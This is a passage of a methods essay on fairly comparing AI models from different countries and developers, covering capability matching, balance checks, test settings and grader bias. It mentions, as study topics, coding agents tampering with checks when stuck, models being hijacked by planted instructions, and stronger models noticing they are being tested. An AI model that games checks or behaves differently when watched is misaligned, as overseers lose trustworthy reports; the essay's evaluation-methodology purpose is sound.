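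The study can still report the rest of each model's profile, so that readers see where a match is poor. On CAISI's tests, for example, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini were within seven percentage points of each other on all eight benchmarks with results for both. They are therefore a much better match than their similar totals alone would show, although CAISI reported no abstract reasoning score for GPT-5.4 mini. Results for individual questions allow much finer profiles. In *Beyond Scores*, Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2026) estimated 35 separate mathematical abilities for 41 models and used them to predict which unseen questions each model would solve, far more accurately than simple baselines did.

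Finally, the researcher can repeat the comparison with models matched on a scale that weights abilities differently, such as an agent benchmark instead of a general index. If B's models are easier to hijack in both comparisons, a difference in agent skill is less likely to explain the gap. If the gap appears only when models are matched on the general index, agent skill may explain it, or the training that made A's models better agents may also have taught them to ignore planted instructions.

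## Choosing the models

Much of the work of a fair comparison comes before the first behaviour test, because no later adjustment can supply data on a model that nobody tested. *Matching Methods for Causal Inference* (Stuart, 2010), a review of matching in medicine and the social sciences, divides a study into two stages. In the design stage, researchers use only background information to decide whom to compare. They look at outcomes only in the analysis stage. The early theory of matching dealt mostly with cases where researchers couldn't afford to follow up everyone. AI evaluators are in a similar position, since every extra model costs money to test.

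For a panel of AI models, the design stage has these steps:

1. State the question and the population of models it is about.
2. List every model that qualifies, with its developer, country, release date, product tier and access (open or closed weights).
3. Measure each model's capability.
4. Find where the groups' capability ranges overlap.
5. Choose pairs of similar models, or groups with similar scores overall.
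6. Check the balance, and return to step 5 if it is poor.
7. Fix the list, and only then run the behaviour tests.

PowerBench, an October 2026 study of requests to gain power or take it from others, is a good example to work through because Martorell and colleagues published a capability score for each of their 24 models.

### From the question to a capability score

Suppose the question is whether equally capable models from US and Chinese developers differ in how often they refuse such requests. The population might then be all current, publicly available models from the two countries. Martorell and colleagues wanted equal numbers of models from each country, a variety of providers, and models that can answer without reasoning first. The last requirement excludes models that always reason, so the results may not hold for them.

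Whether to match on capability at all also depends on the question. Stuart advises against matching on anything the treatment may have changed, and a developer clearly changes how capable its models are. That advice is right for estimating the total effect of origin, but a researcher who wants the direct effect has to depart from it knowingly.

Candidates can come from Epoch AI's table, which lists each model's organisation, country, release date, access and index score. Epoch AI's separate scales for software engineering and mathematics may suit a study of coding agents better. These scores are good enough for a shortlist, but the final match should use capability measured under the same conditions as the behaviour test. Martorell and colleagues gave every model the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond and 200 from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, and averaged the two percentages.

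Some models rank very differently with reasoning switched off. Moonshot's Kimi K3 is level with Claude Opus 4.8 on Epoch AI's index, but without reasoning it scored 67.8, close to the 64.8 of Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's small model. It also scored below Moonshot's older Kimi K2.6, which got 77.4. A researcher relying on the public index would have paired Kimi K3 with a model that might be far more capable under the test conditions.

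### Overlap and pairs

The US models scored from 46.5 to 74.0 and the Chinese models from 51.5 to 77.4, so the overlap runs from 51.5 to 74.0. Keeping only models within this range would exclude Kimi K2.6 at the top and three US models at the bottom. One of the three, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, misses the cutoff by 0.3 points, even though its 95% interval runs from 46.4 to 56.2. It makes more sense to keep a model if it has a close enough counterpart from the other country.

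The simplest way to find counterparts is to rank each country's models from best to worst and pair those with the same rank.

| Chinese model | Score | US model | Score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot) | 77.4 | Claude Sonnet 5 (Anthropic) | 74.0 | +3.4 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro (Xiaomi) | 72.6 | GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 70.3 | +2.3 |
| Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | 67.8 | Claude Haiku 4.5 (Anthropic) | 64.8 | +3.0 |
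| Qwen3.7-Plus (Alibaba) | 62.3 | Gemma 4 31B (Google) | 64.3 | −2.0 |
| Seed 2.1 Turbo (ByteDance) | 61.8 | Inkling (Thinking Machines) | 58.7 | +3.1 |
| Qwen3.8-Flash (Alibaba) | 58.3 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (Google) | 57.5 | +0.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | 57.8 | GPT-5.6 Terra (OpenAI) | 57.0 | +0.8 |
| Hy3 (Tencent) | 56.5 | Nemotron 3 Ultra (Nvidia) | 55.7 | +0.8 |
| Ling 3.0 Flash (InclusionAI) | 53.7 | Grok 4.3 (xAI) | 52.0 | +1.7 |
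| GLM-5.2 (Zhipu, also called Z.ai) | 53.0 | GPT-5.6 Luna (OpenAI) | 51.2 | +1.8 |
| MiniMax-M3 (MiniMax) | 52.8 | Nemotron 3.5 Lightning (Nvidia) | 46.7 | +6.1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B (Alibaba) | 51.5 | Nova 2 Lite (Amazon) | 46.5 | +5.0 |

The Chinese model is ahead in 11 of the 12 pairs, and the average gap across all 12 is 2.2 points. This equals the difference between the two countries' means, so any pairing of the 24 models would give the same average. Pairing shows where the groups differ, but a researcher can shrink the average gap only by leaving models out or weighting them unequally.

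Here the two weakest pairs are the worst matched. Limiting the gap within each pair to 4 points excludes both and leaves ten pairs with an average gap of 1.6 points.

Four points is a loose limit by the standards of other fields. Stuart cites a common rule that, for a single matching variable, amounts to a quarter of a standard deviation, or about 2.1 points in PowerBench. Only six of the rank pairs meet it. But each model's score has a margin of error of 4 to 5 points, so a tighter limit would partly sort models by chance. I think 4 points is a reasonable compromise for a panel this small.

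Pairing models by rank doesn't always give the best ten pairs. If the researcher leaves out Kimi K3 instead of MiniMax-M3 and pairs the rest by rank again, the models in every pair are still within 4 points of each other, and the average gap falls from 1.6 points to 0.1.

### Checking the balance

Martorell and colleagues tested whether the two countries' mean scores differed and found p = 0.53. If country had nothing to do with capability, a gap at least this large would still turn up by chance about half the time. This result does not prove that the groups are balanced. With 12 models on each side and scores this spread out, only a gap of more than about 7 points would have reached the usual threshold of p < 0.05, so the test would miss most gaps that matter.

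Stuart gives two reasons not to use p-values to check balance. First, balance concerns the models on the panel, not some larger population. These 24 models do differ by 2.2 points, and any effect of that difference on their behaviour is already in the results. Second, the p-value depends on the number of models. With the same means and spreads but 200 models per country, it would be about 0.01. Dropping models at random would tend to raise the p-value, which would look like an improvement in balance.

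The standardised difference avoids this problem. It divides the gap by the typical spread of scores within a group:

(60.4 − 58.2) / √((8.3² + 8.8²) / 2) = 0.26

The 8.3 and 8.8 are the standard deviations of the Chinese and US scores. Austin (2009), in *Balance diagnostics for comparing the distribution of baseline covariates between treatment groups*, reports that some researchers treat a standardised difference of 0.1 as a meaningful imbalance. Stuart cites 0.25 as the limit above which a regression can't be trusted to correct the remaining imbalance, and says that one group's variance should be between half and twice the other's. PowerBench is slightly over the 0.25 limit, but its variance ratio of 0.89 is within Stuart's range. The standardised difference falls to 0.18 for the ten rank pairs, and is about 0.01 with MiniMax-M3 in place of Kimi K3.

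Small panels are unlikely to meet these limits by chance. By Austin's formula, two groups of 12 drawn from the same population would have a standardised difference between −0.8 and 0.8 in 95% of cases. So although the models tested do differ, the PowerBench gap is no evidence that Chinese models in general do better on these exams.

The limits are conventions. *Randomization Tests to Assess Covariate Balance When Designing and Analyzing Matched Datasets* (2018) calls such checks rules of thumb, and quotes advice to reduce imbalance "without limit where possible". How much a capability gap matters depends on the behaviour. If the refusal rate changed by half a percentage point for each point of capability, a gap of 2.2 points would create a false difference of 1.1 percentage points, which is small compared with the spread of refusal rates on this panel.

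#### Looking at the whole distribution

A single average can also hide where the groups differ. Austin suggests comparing five numbers for each group:

| | Lowest | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US models | 46.5 | 51.6 | 57.3 | 64.6 | 74.0 |
| Chinese models | 51.5 | 53.4 | 58.1 | 65.1 | 77.4 |

The two countries' models are within a point of each other at the median and the upper quartile. Most of the imbalance is at the ends of the capability range, especially among the weakest models. For a behaviour that changes abruptly at low capability, the panel is therefore less balanced than its average suggests.

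Austin simulated a treatment that has no effect to show how equal averages can mislead. He matched people on two variables, and the averages of both were nearly equal between the groups. But the outcome also depended on the product of the two variables, which he had left out of the match, and the treatment appeared to change the outcome by 0.35. When he included the product, the apparent effect fell to 0.02. The same kind of problem could arise with AI models if, for example, long reasoning changed how strong models behave but had no effect on weak ones. Balancing capability and reasoning length separately would then not be enough.

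Checking the individual benchmarks behind a combined score also helps. The Chinese models lead by 2.8 points on GPQA Diamond and 1.6 on MMLU-Pro, but the gaps within single pairs can be much larger. Seed 2.1 Turbo and Inkling are only about 3 points apart on the combined score, but Seed 2.1 Turbo is 8.6 points ahead on GPQA Diamond and 2.5 points behind on MMLU-Pro.

### Pairs, groups, weights or regression

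Pairing is one of several ways to balance a panel. Applied to PowerBench, the main options give these results:

| Method | Models used | Average Chinese lead |
|---|---|---|
| No matching | 24 | 2.2 |
| Rank pairs within 4 points | 20 | 1.6 |
| The same, with MiniMax-M3 in place of Kimi K3 | 20 | 0.1 |
| All models except the two weakest US ones | 22 | −0.1 |
| Comparison within four capability bands | 24 | 0.5 |
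| Overlap weights | 24 | 0 |

Pairs are the easiest for readers to judge, because anyone can compare DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.6 Terra and decide whether the match is fair. But close pairs become scarce as the researcher matches on more characteristics. Stuart mentions a 1947 study that started with 671 people in one group and 523 in the other, and found only 23 pairs that agreed on all six characteristics.

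Balancing whole groups discards fewer models. In PowerBench, dropping only the two weakest US models brings the group means to 60.6 and 60.5. Martorell and colleagues excluded those two from their comparison of languages because the models' Swahili answers were unusable. That comparison is therefore better balanced than the rest of the study, though they report that including the two models doesn't change its conclusions.

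Another option is to sort the models into bands of similar capability, compare the countries within each band and average the results. Stuart cites a classic finding that five bands remove at least 90% of the bias from a single variable. However, 24 models allow only about four bands of six, which remove roughly three quarters of the gap. The bands also hide some mismatches, as the Chinese models lead by about 3 points in the top and bottom bands and trail by 1.5 and 2.3 in the middle two. The band just below the top has only two US models, so a quarter of the final result would depend on them.

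#### Weighting

Weighting keeps every model but counts some more than others. *Balancing Covariates via Propensity Score Weighting* (Li, Morgan and Zaslavsky, 2016) proposes overlap weights. The researcher first estimates the probability that a model with a given capability score is Chinese. Each US model's weight is this probability, and each Chinese model's weight is one minus it. A model therefore counts more if its score is more typical of the other country's models. In PowerBench, Kimi K2.6 would get a weight of about 0.35 and Claude Sonnet 5 about 0.62. If the probabilities come from a logistic regression on capability, the two groups have exactly the same weighted mean capability.

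Their paper also discusses which models a weighted result describes. Researchers can weight a comparison to represent all the models, one group's models, or the models in each group that resemble those in the other, as overlap weights do. These choices can give different results. In the earlier hijacking example with two slopes, weighting towards B's typical model gives a gap of 6 percentage points, while weighting towards A's gives zero. Both results are correct, so the researcher has to say which models the result describes.

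#### Regression

Regression is the quickest method and uses every model, but it depends on getting the shape of the relationship between capability and behaviour right. Stuart reports that if the true relationship is even moderately curved and the groups differ a lot, a straight-line adjustment can increase the bias. Researchers also have to fit the regression to the behaviour results, so they can easily try several versions and keep the most interesting one.

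Martorell and colleagues left capability out of the regression they used to compare the two countries' refusal rates. Their estimate therefore still includes any effect of the 2.2-point capability gap.

Stuart recommends using matching and regression together. For a panel of this size, that would mean choosing close pairs or balanced groups first, then using regression to correct the small gap that remains. If the correction changes the answer much, the match was probably not good enough.

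### Fixing the list

Several different panels can pass the same balance checks but may lead to different conclusions about behaviour. For example, MiniMax-M3 refused 21% of the power-shifting requests and Kimi K3 refused 9%, so replacing Kimi K3 with MiniMax-M3 raises the average refusal rate of the ten Chinese models by 1.2 percentage points. A researcher who had already seen those rates could justify either list by citing the better balance of one or the simpler rule behind the other.

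The risk of a false positive grows with the number of ways to build the panel. Two capability scales, three limits on the capability gap and two ways of pairing models give 12 possible panels. If their results were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the usual 5% threshold would be 46%. The panels share most of their models, so the true chance is lower, but it is still well above 5%.

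Researchers should settle the list of models before running the behaviour tests. They can try many matches first, as Stuart points out, as long as nobody uses the outcomes to choose between them. This is hard with AI models because researchers often know from earlier tests which models refuse a lot. So it is better to write down a rule, such as "the ten pairs with the smallest average gap, none above 4 points", and accept whatever it selects. The rule should also include substitutes in case a company withdraws a model halfway through.

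The list of models should give exact versions. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) audited how individualist or collectivist models' answers are. It used a dated version of each model where the developer offered one, so that others could repeat its 840 queries on the same models.

### Matching the task to the model

A researcher can give each model tasks that are about equally hard for it, instead of finding equally capable models. Suppose a study asks whether coding agents tamper with the checks when they get stuck. On a fixed set of tasks, weaker agents get stuck more often, so they have more opportunities to cheat. If every agent gets tasks that it can honestly solve about half the time, all the agents have roughly the same number of opportunities.

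In *The Tell-Tale Trace*, Sourav and Balwani (2026) used this idea to study how models' written reasoning goes wrong. They gave five open-weight models logic puzzles at several levels of difficulty. For each model, they selected the levels at which it solved 30% to 90% of the puzzles, so that there were enough successes and failures to compare. Llama 3 70B stayed in this range over four levels. The smaller Llama 3 8B fell below it on harder puzzles, and Qwen3-14B was above it throughout.

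They call the range an ad hoc rule, and it is too wide for comparing developers. A model that solves 90% of its puzzles has 21 times the odds of success of one that solves 30%, yet both count as at their frontier. A range of 45% to 55% would reduce that ratio to 1.5 but would require many more difficulty levels and more attempts at each.

Their main comparison is also uneven in difficulty, because it sets wrong answers by Llama 3 8B beside correct answers by Qwen3-14B to the same puzzles, which were much easier for Qwen3-14B. They sensibly repeated it using correct answers from Llama 3 70B. The failed reasoning was still more repetitive, but it was no longer shorter, and checking no longer made up a larger share of it. Those two differences may therefore reflect the model family more than the causes of failure.

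A big advantage of adjusting difficulty is that the comparison can include a model with no equal among the other developer's models. But the models then do different tasks, and harder tasks may offer different ways to misbehave. Equal success rates also don't make the models equally able. A stronger model may be better at noticing that it is being tested, however hard the task is. The method is also little use for behaviours such as refusing a request for a weapon, which have no task difficulty to adjust.

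### When the strongest model has no counterpart

On most current capability scales, no Chinese model scores as high as the strongest US models, so a matched comparison has to leave those US models out. Researchers can still test them and report their behaviour separately.

Another option is to wait. The best open-weight models are only about four months behind the closed frontier on Epoch AI's index, so one that roughly matches a closed model may well appear before a slow study is finished, though its release date would be later.

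How far open models lag behind closed ones depends on the benchmarks. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis from some time after January 2025, found that open models were 4 to 6 months behind on nine public benchmarks and 8 to 10 months behind on eight private ones. Those lags are out of date, but they show that a researcher who trusts only private tests will find less overlap in capability between the two groups.

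When few models overlap in capability, researchers can also use the same model in several pairs. If only one US model is close to three Chinese ones, it can be matched with all three. Stuart notes that this often reduces bias, but it can leave the result depending on very few models. In this example, a quirk of the US model would count three times.

### When a flagship matches a small model

Matching on capability often pairs models that their developers sell for different purposes. PowerBench, for example, pairs Kimi K3 with Claude Haiku 4.5. Some people will find this unfair to Anthropic, because its small model represents it against Moonshot's flagship, while others will find it unfair to Moonshot, because its flagship is compared with a cheap product.

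Matching by product tier instead doesn't solve the problem, because companies' tiers differ in capability. On *BrainBench* (2026), a test of commonsense reasoning, Claude models outscored their GPT counterparts in every tier, including the flagships. Claude Haiku 4.5 even beat GPT-5.4 by 3.6 percentage points.

Tier labels can also be doubtful. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* describes Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash as flagships and as the most capable available versions of their families. Anthropic also sold the larger Claude Opus 4.5, and Google the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, though the description may be true if "family" means Sonnet or Flash. A difference between the three models could come from their tiers as easily as from their developers.

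The choice of capability measure also affects which tier a model's match comes from. *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index to find the earliest closed model at the same level as each leading open one. It pairs DeepSeek V4 Pro with Claude Sonnet 4.6, from the middle of Anthropic's range. On Epoch AI's index, the April version of V4 Pro was level with GPT-5.4 mini, a small model.

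For open-weight models, researchers sometimes match models by size. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* compares US and Chinese models within three groups: under 10 billion parameters, 10 to 30 billion, and 30 billion or more. This suits a buyer whose computer can only run a small model, but it doesn't equalise capability, and it can't be used for closed models whose developers keep the size secret.

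I would keep the capability match and show each model's tier beside it. If there are enough models, the researcher can repeat the comparison using only pairs from similar tiers. If flagships from one country refuse more than small models from the other, but the gap disappears between small models from the two countries, tier is a more likely explanation than country.

### When open weights line up with country

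If every Chinese model on a panel has open weights and every US model has closed ones, no statistical method can separate the effect of country from the effect of access. Stuart gives a parallel from medicine. If all adolescents who use drugs heavily also drink heavily, a study of them can't separate the effects of the drugs from those of alcohol.

A panel can separate the effects of country and access by including both open-weight and closed models from each country. PowerBench has open-weight models from US developers, including Google's Gemma 4 and Nvidia's Nemotron models, so it can compare them directly with Chinese open-weight models. That comparison leaves out most of the best US models. If the panel also has closed Chinese models, the researcher can compare the countries again among closed models. If the gaps are similar in both comparisons, access is unlikely to explain them.

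Models from a third country can help when a panel lacks one combination of country and openness. Suppose a panel has closed US models, open-weight Chinese models and open-weight French models, all similar in capability. If the French models behave like the Chinese ones, openness explains the gap between the US and Chinese models better than Chinese origin does. If they behave like the US models, Chinese origin becomes a more plausible explanation. But most of the French evidence would come from one company, Mistral, whose practices may not be typical of other developers.

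The choice of third-country models also matters. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026), which places models on a map of cultural values, tests 12 open-weight and proprietary models from four geographic origins. The proprietary models it names are GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, all American. Such a panel can help separate the effects of Chinese origin from those of open weights, but it can't show whether proprietary models from other countries would behave like American ones.

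### Panels built for other questions

A panel can suit its purpose even if its models are badly matched. In *The Digital Afterlife of Empires*, Fukui (2026) asked four models (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o, Grok-3-mini and DeepSeek-V3) 3,000 yes-or-no questions each about the world's writing systems, such as whether a script runs from right to left. Fukui chose these models because they came from four companies in two countries, included both small and large models, and were available through public interfaces.

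Fukui wanted to know whether different models make the same mistakes, and they largely did. The pattern of errors across question types correlated at between 0.85 and 0.98 for every pair of models, and on 172 questions all four gave the same wrong answer. A mixed panel is an advantage here because if models of different sizes from rival companies share an error, the cause is probably something they have in common, such as the text they learned from.

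The same panel would be a poor basis for judging whether Chinese models know more or less about writing systems. Its only Chinese model, DeepSeek-V3, is also the largest of the four by Fukui's ranking, so country and size are completely confounded. Regression couldn't separate their effects, because the panel has no smaller Chinese model and no US model of DeepSeek-V3's rank.

*Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?* (2026), a study of which country's institutions chatbots take for granted, handles a similar limitation well. It tests four US and three Chinese models of mixed sizes, treats each model as the main unit of analysis and uses the two countries only as a secondary way of describing the results. This is sensible for a panel too small for capability matching, because readers can see how each model behaves without assuming that three models represent a country.

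## Test conditions, graders and evaluators with a stake

A capability score describes a model in one set-up. Kimi K3, for example, did much worse in PowerBench with reasoning off than expected from its public score. It scored 67.8, against 77.4 for the older Kimi K2.6, and their 95% intervals don't overlap.

Almost all of the gap comes from GPQA Diamond, where Kimi K2.6 got 75.8% and Kimi K3 got 59.1%. On MMLU-Pro they were only 2.5 points apart. GPQA questions tend to need several steps of working, so Kimi K3 may depend more on reasoning before it answers. But Martorell and colleagues told the models to reply with only the letter of the right option, and a model that ignored this and worked through the problem in its visible answer would have had an advantage. The two models also ran on different hosts.

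Whatever the cause, the researchers could see the drop only because they measured capability with reasoning off, as in the behaviour test. The two tests still differed in how much models could write. In the behaviour test, models had up to 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), so they could think aloud before deciding whether to help. In the capability test, they had to answer with a single letter. A capability test with written answers would have been a closer match.

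### Settings that change the result

#### Reasoning effort

Martorell and colleagues reran eight of their models, four from each country, with reasoning on. The average odds of refusal fell to about a third of their previous level at the first effort setting and a fifth at the second, but the effect varied widely between models. At the second setting, xAI's Grok 4.3 refused 41 percentage points fewer of the requests to take power from someone else, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra changed by at most one point. Turning reasoning on at that setting therefore moves the gap between these two American developers by about 40 points.

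Giving every model the same effort setting doesn't solve this, because the labels mean different things on different models. The lowest setting on GLM-5.2 is called "high". GPT-5.6 Terra on low used a median of 84 reasoning tokens per answer, while DeepSeek V4 Pro on high used 3,427. It is safer to test behaviour at more than one level and measure capability again at each.

#### Token limits

The same token limit can also affect models unequally. In *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail*, Yang and Hou (2026) gave three Qwen and two DeepSeek models 150 mathematics problems each, with reasoning off and a limit of 2,048 tokens. The limit cut off 49 of 450 Qwen answers before they reached a final result, but only 5 of 300 DeepSeek answers. When they raised the limit for the DeepSeek models to 8,192 tokens, no answers were cut off. An accuracy score counts a cut-off answer as wrong, so at 2,048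 tokens it partly measures how briefly a model writes.

In a refusal study, the grader may count an answer cut off by the length limit as a refusal. On PowerBench's English power-shifting requests, the grader marked 59% of cut-off answers as refusals, compared with 14% of the others. Only 17 answers were cut off, so this hardly affected the English results. In Swahili, however, Amazon's Nova 2 Lite hit the limit in 85% of its answers, so Martorell and colleagues left the model out of their language comparison.

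#### Agent software

An agent needs a program that passes its actions to the test environment and returns the results. *OMNILINGUALGAIA2* (Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents on tasks such as managing email and calendars in 11 languages. Six of the agents ran in a program called OpenClaw. Kimi K2.6 scored near zero in OpenClaw because the program dropped the model's reasoning and its requests to use tools. In another program, OpenCode, Kimi K2.6 solved 66.5% of the English tasks within three attempts, more than Gemini 3.1 Pro's 62.2% in OpenClaw.

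Strictly identical software would have made a capable agent look useless. But because of the switch, any comparison of Kimi with the other agents also compares OpenCode with OpenClaw.

#### Smaller settings

The remaining settings get less attention, and in PowerBench several of them partly line up with country.

- System prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message. Martorell and colleagues gave every model the same one, "You are a helpful assistant." This is simple and fair, but many products use much longer instructions that may change what a model refuses.
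- Temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next token. The researchers set it to zero wherever they could. The four models that don't accept the setting are all American: Claude Sonnet 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6. This probably matters more for single answers than for averages over hundreds of requests.
- Numerical precision. Hosts often store a model's parameters in fewer bits to save memory, which can make it slightly worse. Seven of the 12 Chinese models ran at 8 bits, compared with two of the 12 American ones. For eight American models, the endpoint's label gives no precision at all.
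- Host. Provider errors or content filters cut short 0.6% of the responses, and the grader scored them as they were. A filter that belongs to the host can therefore count as the model's refusal. DeepSeek V4 Pro also changed host partway through the study, though at the same precision.

### Identical settings or recommended ones

Researchers can run every model under the same settings or run each under the settings its developer recommends. Identical settings show how models differ in one fixed set-up, which is informative if that set-up suits them all about equally well. Recommended settings show how models differ when each runs as its developer intended, so the results also reflect the developer's skill at configuring its model. Buyers will usually want the comparison to include that skill, but researchers studying training may not.

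CAISI combined developer-recommended settings with common ones when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro. It followed DeepSeek's recommendations for temperature, system prompt, context length and maximum reasoning. For the agent tests, however, it gave every model the same simple agent program and the same token budget, for example a million weighted tokens per task on PortBench. This compromise is reasonable because temperature has no natural common value across models, whereas a bigger budget or better agent software would give one model help that the others lacked.

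CAISI's check against DeepSeek's published GPQA Diamond result took little effort and was useful, because the wrong prompt format or a damaged copy of the weights would probably have lowered the score. But GPQA is a question-and-answer exam, so the check didn't test the agent software, and V4 Pro's largest deficits included agent tasks. Kimi K2.6 could have passed such a check and still scored near zero in OpenClaw.

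V4 Pro scored 74% on SWE-Bench Verified, an agent test, so a failure that severe is unlikely here. A smaller handicap is harder to rule out. CAISI says its scores on that benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its prompts, agent software and token budgets. If those choices lower some models' scores more than others', they also affect the comparison. Reproducing one published agent result for each developer would test this.

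If the budget allows, it is best to run the comparison under both identical and recommended settings, measuring capability separately under each. A gap that appears only under identical settings may arise because those settings suit one developer.

### Checking the grader

Most behaviour tests produce text that has to be scored. Martorell and colleagues had almost 500,000 responses, so they used a grader model, DeepSeek V4 Flash. They gave it only the request and the response, and it classed a response as a refusal when nothing substantial in it advanced the user's goal.

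They checked the grader on 60 English responses that people had also labelled. It agreed with the majority of the human labels on 88% of them. Raw agreement can be misleading, so they also report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For refusals, kappa was 0.77 between the grader and human annotators, higher than the 0.62 between pairs of human annotators. On harmfulness, the grader agreed with people on 90% of the 60 responses, but people marked six as harmful and the grader marked none. Labeling every response "not harmful" without reading it would produce the same agreement, so kappa was 0. Martorell and colleagues rightly left out the harmfulness results.

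They also had an OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 nano, regrade the responses of five models. Kappa between the two graders ranged from 0.77 to 0.80 across the eight languages. Yet the DeepSeek grader counted 16.0% of the English responses as refusals, and the OpenAI grader counted 12.0%. Much of the disagreement was over answers that steer the user towards a different goal. A refusal rate from one study therefore can't be compared with a rate from another study that used a different grader.

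Scoring by fixed rules doesn't rely on a grader model's judgement, but it can still favour one developer. In Yang and Hou's mathematics test, an automatic answer-checker put DeepSeek 7.9 points behind Qwen. Yang and Hou then had three language models re-examine answers that the checker had marked wrong, and accepted a correction only if all three agreed. After these corrections, DeepSeek was 6.9 points ahead of Qwen.

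They warn that the re-examination covered 93% of DeepSeek's failed answers but only 31% of Qwen's. Of the Qwen answers it missed, 49 had been cut off by the token limit and had no final result to regrade. Even if the other four were all correct, DeepSeek would still lead by 6 points. The token limit is the bigger problem for that lead, because Qwen could have moved back in front if it had finished its cut-off answers and got most of them right.

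### Whether graders favour their own family

If a Qwen grader scores Qwen's answers higher than other models' answers, the grader may be biased, or Qwen's answers may be better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) points out that the usual measure, which compares a grader's scores for its own answers and other models' answers, can't distinguish between these explanations. The paper instead compares the grader's scores with trusted "gold" judgments.

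*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) separates a grader's favoritism toward its own model family from the quality of the answers, without a gold standard. A grader from each of four open-weight families chose between answers by every pair of families, making 9,312 judgments in all. Graders judged answers from other models in their family, but never their own. The study then compared how each family did with its own grader and with the other three. Since the answers are the same in both cases, their quality cancels out.

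| Family | Support from its own grader | Support from the other graders | Family advantage | Advantage by the usual measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 points | 5.7 points |
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 points | 16.0 points |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 points | −0.4 points |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 points | 5.6 points |

The usual measure of bias compares a grader's support for its own family with its support for the others. Qwen and Yi actually give their own families about the same advantage, but this measure makes Qwen look heavily biased and Yi look fair because Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst.

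All four graders favoured models from their own family, by 6.7 points on average. Adding blind human judgments of quality to the analysis did not shrink the effect, but those judgments were noisy, and the two annotators agreed on only 266 of 400 comparisons. Familiarity may be part of the cause, because text from a grader's own family was easier for it to predict. Numerical precision was not a cause, since the average was still 6.6 points when Awuni and colleagues reran the graders at 16 bits instead of about 4.

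Other studies find a less uniform pattern. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) made the same kind of comparison. Its Gemma and Llama graders scored their own families slightly higher than the other graders did, by 3.8 and 2.6 points, but its Qwen grader scored its own family 2.8 points lower. In *Play Favorites* (2025), Claude and GPT graders tended to give higher scores to models from their own families after an adjustment for quality. When grading their own answers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the GPT models showed a positive bias, two older Claude models showed almost none, and Llama 3 8B showed a negative one.

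Favouritism is therefore common enough to be worth checking for, but it varies too much to correct with a standard figure. Most of this evidence comes from older models judging which answer is better, which is more subjective than judging whether a model refused, so the bias in a refusal study may well be smaller.

#### A crossed test

The most direct check is to have graders from two model families each score models from both. The same design works for anything else a model contributes to a test. Caciolai and colleagues used Google's Gemma to translate their tasks and also tested it as an agent, so the translations could have favored Gemma. To check this, they had Qwen translate the same tasks and tested both models as agents on both versions.

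| Agent | Tasks translated by Gemma | Tasks translated by Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 31.2% solved | 27.2% solved |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 32.7% solved | 28.9% solved |

Qwen is the weaker translator, and both agents did worse on its translations, Gemma by 4.1 points and Qwen by 3.8. Gemma's home advantage is the difference between the two losses, about 0.3 points. The estimates for individual languages were all within 3.3 points of zero, so a large advantage is unlikely.

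PowerBench's regraded answers allow a rough version of this test. The figures for the other four models follow from the published averages.

| Models | Refusals, DeepSeek grader | Refusals, OpenAI grader | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 11.8% | 10.1% | 1.7 points |
| The other four models | about 17.1% | about 12.5% | 4.6 points |

Switching from the OpenAI grader to the DeepSeek grader raised the refusal rate of DeepSeek's own model, V4 Pro, by about 3 points less than it raised the rates of the other four models. The DeepSeek grader may be more lenient towards its own developer's model, or V4 Pro may redirect users less often, since the two graders tend to disagree about redirections. One of the other four models comes from OpenAI, so any leniency by the OpenAI grader towards that model would also affect the comparison. A 3-point error in one model's refusal rate would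 change the Chinese average by only a quarter of a point, but it could matter in a direct comparison of DeepSeek with another company.

Human labels could show whether a grader treats one developer differently if there were enough of them for each developer. The 60 labelled responses, ten from each of six models, are too few.

Adding graders helps only if they make different errors. *Chain-of-Models* (2026) found that having a second model from the same family check a grader recovered only part of the accuracy lost to bias, and that which outside checker worked best depended on the bias. In PowerBench, majority votes among three or five graders agreed with people slightly less often than the best single graders did. A sensible minimum is to include one grader from outside all the families being compared and have people review the answers where it disagrees with the main grader.

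### When a developer tests its rivals

A developer that evaluates its competitors has an interest in the result, but it can also bias the comparison without meaning to. It picks tests for problems it already worries about, knows its own models better than its competitors' models, and may have trained its own models to pass the same tests.

In the best-documented case, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's public models in the summer of 2025. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 alongside four of its own models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. The tests covered conflicts between instructions, jailbreaks, hallucination and scheming. OpenAI used the Claude models through a public API, usually with reasoning on, and both companies relaxed some external safeguards to keep them from interfering with the tests.

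OpenAI said it wasn't aiming for exact comparisons, because its access to the two companies' models and its familiarity with them differed. It had adapted its tests only slightly. Because it had designed the tests to be difficult, failure rates don't show how often models misbehave in ordinary use. OpenAI warned readers against sweeping conclusions.

#### Tests built around one developer's models

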